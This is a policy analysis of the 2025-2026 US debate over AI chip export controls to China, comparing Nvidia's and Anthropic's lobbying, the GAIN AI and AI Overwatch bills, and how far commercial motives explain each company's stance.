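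The argument also applies only to chips that Nvidia has yet to make. In spring 2025 the company wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments, which suggests that it had few other buyers for the chips. Selling leftover H20s to China that summer probably didn't reduce the supply for American customers, though a new production run could have.

People disagreed about whether there was a chip shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. Soon after, Huang told investors that "everything is sold out" and described AI start-ups scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later said he had meant chips for rent in the cloud, not chips for sale. The technology analyst Paul Triolo made the same distinction and thought that waits of several months might be normal for such complicated products. Still,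 a cloud company that has rented out all its chips will usually want to buy more.

A company can't use more chips if it lacks the space or power to run them. Brookings quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer as saying in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power rather than chips, and Amazon's chief executive also named power as a possible bottleneck. So the largest buyers may have had little use for extra chips that autumn, while smaller ones were waiting for them. Nvidia's claim that its foreign sales deprived Americans of nothing was too sweeping. Allen was closer to right about new production, at least in the short term. Over several years, TSMC can add factories, and orders from China would give it a reason to do so.

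### Other objections to the bill

In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, published by Allen's think tank, CSIS, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell took the opposite side from Allen. He called the bill protectionist because it rationed chips in favour of American buyers instead of identifying which exports were dangerous. He also thought the paperwork could slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers, and that lost revenue would leave chipmakers with less to spend on innovation.

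Howell had a point about protectionism, because a right of first refusal allows or blocks a sale to China based on whether an American buyer wants the chip, not on whether the chip is dangerous. His claim that the H20 posed no threat was weaker. He relied on Nvidia having designed it to comply with earlier rules, but those rules had not limited memory bandwidth, the feature that worried Anthropic. He also expected Chinese chipmakers to meet demand at home and soon compete abroad. That looks premature, given Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

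Brookings focused on how the certifications would affect bargaining. It argued that a Chinese buyer who knows an American buyer can take over the deal at the last minute will offer less for the chips, and that a foreign chipmaker can use the public notice to win the order. This might matter in an ordinary market, but it is hard to believe it would in one where Chinese buyers were paying smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price.

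The objection to the word "backlog" is stronger. The bill defined a backlog as a failure to meet orders within standard delivery times. If Nvidia considered six months standard and an official considered four months standard, the official would see a large backlog in the same orders where Nvidia saw none. A fault at TSMC could also create a backlog after Nvidia had certified in good faith that it expected none, and officials could then accuse the company of carelessness.

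### How the bill failed

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure by late September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Like Huang, he argued that American firms needed to sell more widely or lose to Huawei. The Senate nevertheless passed its defence bill with the measure in it on 9 October. The House version had no equivalent, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep the measure. Supporters also introduced separate bills in both chambers around the start of November.

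AI companies said little in public about the bill at first. That autumn, Transformer found that no major frontier lab had published a formal statement on it, although Amodei openly supported export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that backed the bill, suggested that labs were afraid Nvidia would move them "to the back of the line". In November, press reports listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the bill's backers. Brookings criticized the bill a few weeks later even though Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, so its donors' interests do not explain its position.

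AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* (2025) reported that Huang visited Washington on 3 December 2025 and met separately with Trump and with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. Huang and the senators discussed H20 and Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia's Huang Talked H20, Blackwell Chips With Senators* (Reilly, 2025), which cites Mike Rounds, one of the senators. By then the GAIN AI Act was out of the defence bill. Huang called its exclusion "wise", according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA stock CEO discusses chip export controls with Trump*, and he answered a question about smuggling by citing the weight of the machines, as he had in May.

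Nvidia won, with a good deal of help from the White House. A year later, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

### The H200 decision

The day before Huang's visit, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control in its AI competition with China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He praised the administration for refusing to sell Blackwell chips to China and asked it to refuse H200-class chips as well. He warned that relaxing the controls could come to look like "strategic folly" on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

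Chhabra did not mention the GAIN AI Act in his written statement. He wanted Washington to keep the chips from China even if there were no American buyers for them. He also asked for tighter controls on chipmaking machines and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips and models. Anthropic had already stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, a step it said went against its short-term profit.

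Chhabra was right that China was far behind, but he greatly overstated the gap in chip production. He said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably produced a hundred times as many. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of one chip model alone in 2024. A hundred times that is 20 million, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output for all of 2026.

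Trump approved H200 sales to China later that month. New export rules and a way to collect a 25 percent fee from exporters followed in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. Lawfare described the policy as a break with years of bipartisan agreement that China should not have the best chips. Nvidia had gone from defending the H20, which it had weakened to comply with the rules, to selling a chip the rules had kept out of China.

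Both companies probably expected large sales to follow. Nvidia wanted the revenue, and Anthropic feared that the sales would end China's chip shortage. The Commerce Department granted licences in May 2026, but few buyers came forward. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter. The department was still licensing sales to particular Chinese firms in July, according to Forkast, but Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip in China.

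The weak sales support Anthropic's prediction that exports would not divert China from pursuing self-reliance. But they also mean that the decision Anthropic had warned about gave China very little compute.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 18 December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists six other Republicans as the original co-sponsors. The bill had two main parts:

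1. A ban of at least two years on selling Blackwell chips to China, which would turn the administration's existing policy into law.
2. A 30-day review of licences for other advanced chips, during which Congress could block a sale.

Unlike the GAIN AI Act, it did not depend on whether there was a shortage, so Nvidia's claim about supply no longer rebutted it. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) compares the review to the way Congress oversees arms sales. Both chambers must vote against an arms sale to stop it, and the president can veto their decision. If chip reviews work the same way, Congress would rarely block a licence that the president wanted to grant, though a company might not apply for one that was sure to cause a fight.

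Sacks opposed this bill too. Its critics argued that the permitted chips were not the most advanced and that exports would keep Beijing dependent on American technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republicans on the committee a fact sheet with counterarguments, including China's admission that it needed better chips to beat the United States. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026.

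Amodei went to the Capitol the following month. He met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then met privately with Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reported. He had said in January that he wanted Congress to end exports of advanced chips to China, require transparency from AI developers and tax very wealthy AI executives. Afterward, Warren announced that she and Banks would introduce a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, which she called a "re-work" of the GAIN AI Act.

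The bill had already passed its House committee almost unanimously before Amodei arrived, and Warren and Banks had wanted tighter controls for some time. Still, his meetings probably helped show senators that a leading American AI company supported tighter controls. In May, Anthropic's paper *2028* restated the company's case for them.

Huang declined to testify to the same committee in June and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

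### The defence bill of 2026

Supporters of tighter controls tried the defence bill again in 2026. A July news item on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that senior senators had agreed to include three measures in their version. One was the AI Overwatch Act, with the Blackwell ban cut from two years to 18 months. The others were:

- **The Chip Security Act**, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. A similar House bill had passed committee in March by 42 votes to 0.
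- **The MATCH Act**, which would press allies to restrict the machines that China uses to make chips. If they did not, American rules would apply to their companies' machines.

Nvidia and the chip designer AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). A trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google wrote to congressional leaders in September to oppose the Chip Security Act. It argued that foreign customers would distrust American technology if the government even appeared to have more control over it. Roll Call, citing Axios, names Anthropic as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying.

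By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate did not take up its version before the November elections. Huang then resigned and returned, and new questions arose about Megaspeed. According to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms in late November.

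Nvidia began to make concessions. On 30 November it announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its chip-tracking software, which can support government audits. Less than three months earlier, its trade association had warned that compulsory tracking would drive customers away. If Nvidia can now require these customers to use it, either the warning was exaggerated or the company has decided that smuggling will hurt it more than losing customers.

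Huang went further in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, saying that America should always have the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). This is close to the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, and Banks asked him, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. He could consistently hold that Nvidia should choose to serve Americans first and that a law would do it badly. But if Nvidia has to put American buyers ahead of others, it is admitting that they compete for the same chips, which it denied in 2025.

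Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, accepted all three measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying he had never before signalled his support. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the negotiators needed.

Senior senators had accepted the bills in July, before the scandal, though the scandal may have won Scott over. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of Brookings, who thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

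### The rules in December 2026

| Subject | Rule on 5 December 2026 | What the agreed bills would change |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for China | Exporters need a licence, which the administration has declined to offer | A ban for at least 18 months |
| H200s for China | Commerce decides case by case | Congress would have 30 days to block a licence |
| Chips for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Exporters have needed a licence since 16 November | Tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips |
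| Chinese companies renting chips abroad | American rules have generally allowed it | New limits on remote access |
| Chipmaking machines from allies | Allied governments set their own controls alongside American ones | Allies would have 150 days to match American controls |
| First call for American buyers | No such right | No change |

The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because it was not selling those chips to China anyway. Faisal reports that the company took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there last quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, and has told investors to expect nothing from China. The ban would mainly stop Trump from changing the policy, whether on his own or after another visit from Huang. If the ban became law in December, its 18 months would end around June 2028, slightly after the two or three years in which Anthropic had said in April 2025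 that controls would do the most good.

The limits on remote access could matter much sooner. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get more than a third of their compute from rented foreign chips, which don't have to cross a border. Enforcing the limits would require cloud companies to identify their real customers, because a shell company can rent a chip in Malaysia at least as easily as it can buy one.

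## How far do commercial interests explain the two positions?

Commercial interest explains most of Nvidia's position. It also explains why Anthropic supported export controls, but not why it pushed harder for them than other American labs did, since those labs would also have gained from weaker Chinese competitors and a better supply of chips. Anthropic depended less on Nvidia than some of them did, which made it easier to speak up. Conviction probably explains the rest of the difference, though a company known for its concern about safety can also benefit commercially from acting on that concern.

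### What Nvidia stood to lose in China

Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters. The April figures below come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the July figures come from its next quarterly report (Nvidia, 2026).

| Quarter ending | Total revenue | From customers based in China and Hong Kong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $9.7 billion | 22% |
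| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 9% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 6% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.9 billion | 8% |

These figures are a poor guide to what the controls cost. A Chinese computer maker can buy from Nvidia and ship the machines to another country, and the totals include products such as gaming cards. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia shipped no data centre chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H20 and H200) to China but took in $4.6 billion from customers based there.

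The $8 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in the quarter to July 2025 is a better measure. That was about 15 percent of the revenue it would otherwise have had, and it came on top of the $4.5 billion charge Nvidia had already taken. But the company has grown so fast that $8 billion would have added only about 7 percent to its revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

Nvidia earned very little from its victories in Washington. By November 2025 it had sold only about $50 million worth of H20s under the new licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). It had sold 90 times as much in its last quarter before the licence requirement. The H200 did little better. Beijing restricted its sales, and Nvidia took a further charge of $0.4 billion for excess stock and orders. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no revenue from data centre processors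 in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Keeping the world's developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software, is worth more to the company than sales in China. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, partly because its customers find it hard to switch. At that margin, winning the whole $50 billion Chinese market would bring in $37.5 billion a year in gross profit. Nvidia's worldwide revenue is now running at about $463 billion a year, so it would lose the same amount if a Chinese competitor became good enough to force it to cut prices everywhere by just over 8 percent. Nvidia therefore has reason to compete for Chinese developers even when it can sell them very little.

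Nvidia has given its investors the same warning. Early in 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told them that Chinese competitors were making progress and could "disrupt the structure of the global AI industry" in the long term, according to *Nvidia has another record quarter amid record capex spends*. Companies don't usually gain by telling shareholders about a threat, so this is some evidence that Nvidia believes what it tells Washington. The evidence is limited because officials also hear investor calls and companies have to disclose serious risks.

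Nvidia's support for open-weight models also fits its interests. It told investors in August 2026 that demand for these models promotes use of its products, but that it could lose business if the models run mainly on competitors' chips. It also warned that restrictions on supporting other companies' models could hurt its results. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

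### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic could gain from the controls in two ways: Chinese competitors would have weaker models, and American companies would have more chips.

Amodei played down the threat from Chinese competitors in January 2026, saying that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to them, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so his claim would mean that Chinese labs were costing it little. But a start-up that downloads a free Chinese model may never talk to Anthropic's sales staff, so Anthropic would not count it as a lost deal. Amodei also spoke six months before the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

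Free models could also force Anthropic to lower its prices. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, the company said in 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A 10 percent price cut would reduce that by $4.7 billion.

Anthropic has a large financial stake in the supply of chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure alone. If the existing contracts fix the price, cheaper chips would save Anthropic money mainly on compute it has yet to order.

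One contract suggests how badly Anthropic needs compute. Augment reports that the company pays $1.25 billion a month for a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. If the fee covers only that site, it comes to about $68,000 per GPU each year, nearly three times the price Anthropic gave for an H100 in 2025. However, the fee also pays for the building, electricity and other equipment.

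Anthropic was much smaller when the dispute began. Its revenue was running at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But it already expected training to cost tens of billions of dollars, so it could foresee needing a great many chips.

### Who gains when China cannot buy?

Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips at a cost of $7,500 each and sells them for $30,000 each. At that price, buyers outside China want all 100 and Chinese buyers want another 25. If Washington bars sales to China, the effect depends on whether Nvidia raises its prices when chips are short and whether it can make more chips.

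- **Nvidia keeps the price at $30,000 and has a waiting list.** With China in the market, buyers outside China get 80 chips and Chinese buyers get 20. Excluding China gives the outside buyers 20 more, and Nvidia earns the same as before.
- **Nvidia raises the price until demand matches supply.** Suppose that happens at $36,000, with the chips again splitting 80 to 20. Excluding China brings the price back down to $30,000, so outside buyers get more chips at a lower price and Nvidia earns less.
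- **Nvidia can make 125 chips.** Everyone gets what they want at $30,000. Excluding China now does nothing for buyers elsewhere, and Nvidia loses a fifth of its profit.

| Situation | Chips for buyers outside China, with China in the market | With China excluded | Nvidia's gross profit, with China in the market | With China excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply, waiting list | 80 | 100 | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |
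| Fixed supply, higher price | 80 | 100 | $2.85 million | $2.25 million |
| Supply can grow | 100 | 100 | $2.81 million | $2.25 million |

If there is a waiting list, the tariff on H200s makes Chinese customers even less attractive. Nvidia owes 25 percent when it brings the chips into the United States for inspection, and it has been unable to pass that cost on. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff could reach $7,500 and cut the profit from $22,500 to $15,000. Nvidia would then earn more by selling the same chip to an American customer.

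The supply of Nvidia's chips is tight for months at a time but grows over several years. In August 2026 Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints", but in the three months to July it had raised its commitments to suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing, from $119 billion to $279 billion. By November they had reached $390 billion. Nvidia can get more chips if it orders them early enough, and a Chinese market would give it a reason to order more.

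The rapid growth in computing power limits what American buyers can gain from excluding China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China. If other buyers had received China's share, they would have had 11 percent more, which is about six weeks of growth at that rate. In an open market China might take more, perhaps 22 percent, which was Chinese companies' share of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025. Excluding China would then give other buyers the equivalent of about three months of growth.

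Three months is valuable to a lab in a close race, but Anthropic's American competitors would get extra chips too. If Anthropic buys a tenth of the chips sold outside China in the example, excluding China raises its purchases from 8 chips to 10 and those of the other buyers outside China from 72 to 90. Anthropic gains an advantage over the Chinese labs but not over OpenAI or Google. The chip shortage therefore gives all the American labs a similar reason to support the controls.

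The example also suggests why Anthropic focused on the next few years and Nvidia on the next decade. Anthropic gains most from the controls while supply is short, and Nvidia has more to lose later. Each company may sincerely believe in its timescale, but that timescale also suits its business.

### Why Anthropic could afford to annoy Nvidia

Anthropic does much of its work on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and both companies have invested in Anthropic. Transformer reported in the autumn of 2025 that some people thought this was why Anthropic was willing to upset Nvidia.

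Its larger supply agreements since then look like this, with capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power:

| Supplier | Agreement | Capacity | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud computing, November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | Nvidia |
| Google and Broadcom | Signed in April 2026 | 5 GW | Google TPUs |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Amazon Trainium |
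| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | 0.3 GW at the Memphis site | Nvidia |

On these figures, Anthropic has arranged about eight times as much capacity with Amazon and Google as with the suppliers that use Nvidia's chips. The ratio exaggerates Anthropic's short-term independence from Nvidia, because the largest agreements cover data centres that will take years to build, whereas the Memphis site already has its GPUs. The table also leaves out a second SpaceX site, Colossus 2, where Anthropic has access to additional GPUs.

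Other labs may have felt less free to speak, and they had good reason to say nothing if they feared that Nvidia would move them to the back of the line for chips, as Chris MacKenzie suggested. Labs often rent Nvidia's chips through cloud companies, so Nvidia would have to punish one of its own large customers to hurt them. But it may know which labs are renting its chips. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia estimated that a single AI research company accounted for a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by renting from its customers.

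MacKenzie gave no example of Nvidia doing this. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but Nvidia responded to Anthropic's criticism by investing in the company.

### The November 2025 deal

On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced agreements with Nvidia and Microsoft. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers from Nvidia and Anthropic would also work together for the first time to adapt Claude to Nvidia's chips and Nvidia's future chips to Claude. Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider.

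Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* noted that such deals were prompting questions because the money goes in a circle. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. If a third of the $30 billion Anthropic is to pay Microsoft ends up with Nvidia, Nvidia will have taken in as much in sales as it invested, and it will still own the shares.

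Nvidia had probably paid some of the money by February 2026, but it is unclear whether it has paid the rest. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation, and according to AllMind the total included "a portion" of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia put $18.6 billion into infrastructure funds and private companies, including some AI developers, but did not say how much went to Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) still described the $10 billion as a commitment.

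If Nvidia had invested all $10 billion in Anthropic at February's valuation, it would have received about 2.6 percent of the company. By June, when Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion, that stake would have been worth about $25 billion. Google's stake of roughly 14 percent was worth about $135 billion.

The money was not decisive for either company. Nvidia earned $10 billion in about 15 days in the quarter to July 2026, and by then it held $99 billion of investments in other companies. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Nvidia probably wanted to keep a fast-growing customer from moving entirely to other companies' chips. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* noted that Anthropic's earlier deals with Amazon and Google could have sidelined Nvidia.

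Anthropic did not soften its position after the announcement. Two weeks later, its head of national security asked senators to keep H200s out of China. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called the decision to sell them "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He also questioned Nvidia's argument that selling chips abroad builds American influence, according to Analytics India Magazine. The following month, Anthropic took some of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised, and Amodei went to Congress to argue for a ban on Nvidia's sales.

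The comparison with nuclear weapons was poor, whatever its motive. North Korea could use a bomb immediately, while a Chinese company would still have to build something dangerous with an H200, and most buyers would use the chip for ordinary business. But the remark shows that Nvidia's investment had not made Amodei cautious.

Huang's tone toward Anthropic became much warmer. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. When the deal was announced five months later, he praised Anthropic's "seminal work in AI safety" and said Nvidia's engineers loved Claude Code, its programming tool. In May 2026, four months after the Davos remarks, he told investors about a coming expansion with Anthropic, according to *Nvidia posts another record quarter, reveals $43 billion of holdings in startups* (2026). These remarks show no sign that Nvidia gave Anthropic lower priority as a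 customer.

Huang's policy positions did not change when his tone did. Two weeks after the deal, he discussed chip exports with Trump and Republican senators in Washington, and in September 2026 he was still telling the industry to run as fast as it could. He did not move closer to Anthropic's view on supplying America first until December 2026, when he was under pressure over smuggling.

The deal is a good test of the suspicion that Anthropic would drop its criticism if Nvidia paid it, but a much weaker test of whether Anthropic believes its own argument. Agreeing to use a gigawatt of Nvidia systems gave Anthropic even more reason to want those chips kept for American buyers, so someone who thinks it supports the controls to secure its own supply would also have expected it to keep supporting them.

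### What other companies did

Business interests explain the positions of some companies but not all of them. If they were the only factor, companies that sell chips would oppose export controls and companies that build models would support them.

| Company | Main interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Sells AI chips | Lobbied to remove or soften the chip measures of 2026 |
| Oracle | Rents out chips in data centres around the world | Supported controls on China but opposed the Diffusion Rule |
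| Microsoft and Amazon | Buy chips in huge numbers and rent them out | Reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act |
| OpenAI | Builds models, with Nvidia's financial support | Published no formal position on the GAIN AI Act in autumn 2025 |
| Google | Designs chips, rents them out and builds models | Belongs to a trade association that opposed compulsory chip tracking |

AMD best fits the commercial explanation. It had the same interest as Nvidia, since the administration cleared some of its chips for China along with Nvidia's H200, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* (2026). It also lobbied on the same side. This suggests that Huang's personality and views about AI aren't needed to explain Nvidia's position.

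Oracle, which is neither a chip vendor nor a leading developer of AI models, is probably the clearest case of a company taking the position that suited its business. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, argued in February 2025 that export controls were important for keeping large numbers of the latest GPUs from China. But in *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) called the Diffusion Rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable". Oracle wanted to build data centres abroad, and the rule would have limited how many chips it could put in them.

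Glueck's complaint had some substance. An American cloud company could place up to a quarter of its computing power in Tier 2 countries, and up to 7 percent in any one of them. If it used the full 7 percent in each, it would reach the Tier 2 limit after three and a half countries, leaving nothing for the other 140 or so that Glueck counted. He was less convincing when he argued that chips in a cloud company's data centre were no threat because the company knew exactly where they were. Chinese labs can rent those chips without moving them, and many already do.

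Microsoft and Amazon design their own AI chips, yet they reportedly backed a bill that would have restricted chip sales. They also buy enormous numbers of chips from Nvidia, and the bill would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones. Whether a company buys or sells scarce chips therefore explains its position better than whether it is an AI lab or a chip vendor.

OpenAI does not fit either division. It builds models and needs huge numbers of chips, so one would expect it to side with Anthropic. But it published no formal position on the GAIN AI Act in the autumn of 2025, and a year later its trade association opposed compulsory tracking. OpenAI has much closer financial ties to Nvidia than Anthropic does. In February 2026 Nvidia committed to investing $30 billion in OpenAI, and in August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments connected with OpenAI's leases on a site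 in Ohio. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. Relying on this much help gives OpenAI an obvious reason not to campaign against Nvidia's exports.

Google's position is the hardest to explain by dependence on Nvidia, because Google has its own chips, the TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped enough in the third quarter of 2026 to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Google also owns part of Anthropic and competes with Chinese labs, so it could have supported the controls at least as safely as Anthropic did. Instead, its trade association lobbied against one of them. Google may not agree with everything the association does, and it has foreign customers who might dislike the tracking. But its example suggests that being free to criticise Nvidia was not enough to make a lab do it.

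Anthropic also wanted H200s kept from China even if no American company wanted to buy them. A lab concerned only with getting more chips would have little reason to ask for this, but a lab that wanted weaker Chinese competitors would, as would one that feared what the Chinese government might do with advanced AI. Comparing Anthropic with other companies cannot separate those last two motives.

### Positions that cost money

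A company gives better evidence of what it believes when acting on that belief could hurt its business. Anthropic turned away paying customers when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, but this also made it harder for Chinese competitors to train their models on Claude's answers, so it was partly protecting itself. Criticising Nvidia and the Trump administration was also risky, because Anthropic needs Nvidia's chips and the administration's permission to operate.

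By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic mentions the danger to humanity only briefly in its prospectus, and plays down both the risks of AI and how much it would sacrifice for safety. It says it will not slow down alone. Its central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails. Amodei had described something close to this plan as a reason to slow the whole industry down.

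Someone could reasonably hold both views, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without stopping anyone else. The prospectus also counts against the idea that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to impress investors, since the company would then have said more about catastrophe there. But it suggests that Anthropic is willing to give up only some revenue for its beliefs, and is less willing when the cost is large.

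Anthropic's support for export controls also became more qualified when they applied to its own products. In 2026 the US government suspended all access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using what the company described as an export control directive. Anthropic objected that officials were imposing a heavy restriction for too little benefit, much as Nvidia had objected to the Diffusion Rule.

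Nvidia has made fewer commercial sacrifices. In November 2026 it said it would require foreign cloud specialists to use its tracking software, which could reduce its sales, but by then governments were investigating smuggling and Congress was considering a law to require tracking. There is no comparable case of Nvidia supporting a restriction on its exports before the company came under pressure.

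That doesn't make Huang insincere. He says that selling American chips around the world is good for America, and it is certainly good for Nvidia, so acting on this belief seldom costs the company money. An honest chief executive and a cynical one would have behaved in much the same way. Anthropic has faced a few more situations where its stated beliefs conflicted with its short-term profits, so there is more evidence both for and against its sincerity.

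### Why a motive does not settle whether a claim is true

Each company had the same motive for claims that held up and claims that did not. Nvidia wanted to sell to China when it correctly predicted that Huawei would take much of its market there, and also when Huang wrongly denied that there was any evidence of diversion. Anthropic wanted tighter controls when it correctly warned about large-scale smuggling, and also when it presented the baby bump case, without evidence, as an evasion of export controls.

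A company's motive affects how much its statements count as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that large-scale smuggling exists. If a neutral expert would report smuggling 90 percent of the time when it exists and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't, the expert's report raises that chance to 90 percent. If a company that wants tighter controls would report it 95 percent of the time when it exists and 90 percent of the time when it doesn't, the company's report raises the chance from 50 percent to only about 51 percent, because the company would probably have said it anyway.

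The company's commercial interest is a reason to give its statement little weight, but not a reason to think the statement false. If the company also produces customs records or a court filing, readers can check those separately, and they are as good evidence as if a university had found them.

By the same reasoning, a statement that hurts the speaker deserves more weight. Huang had strong reasons to keep denying the smuggling. Suppose there was a 40 percent chance that he would admit it if it was happening and a 1 percent chance if it was not. His testimony to the Senate would then raise the probability of smuggling from 50 percent to about 98 percent, far more than Anthropic could have raised it by repeating its warning.
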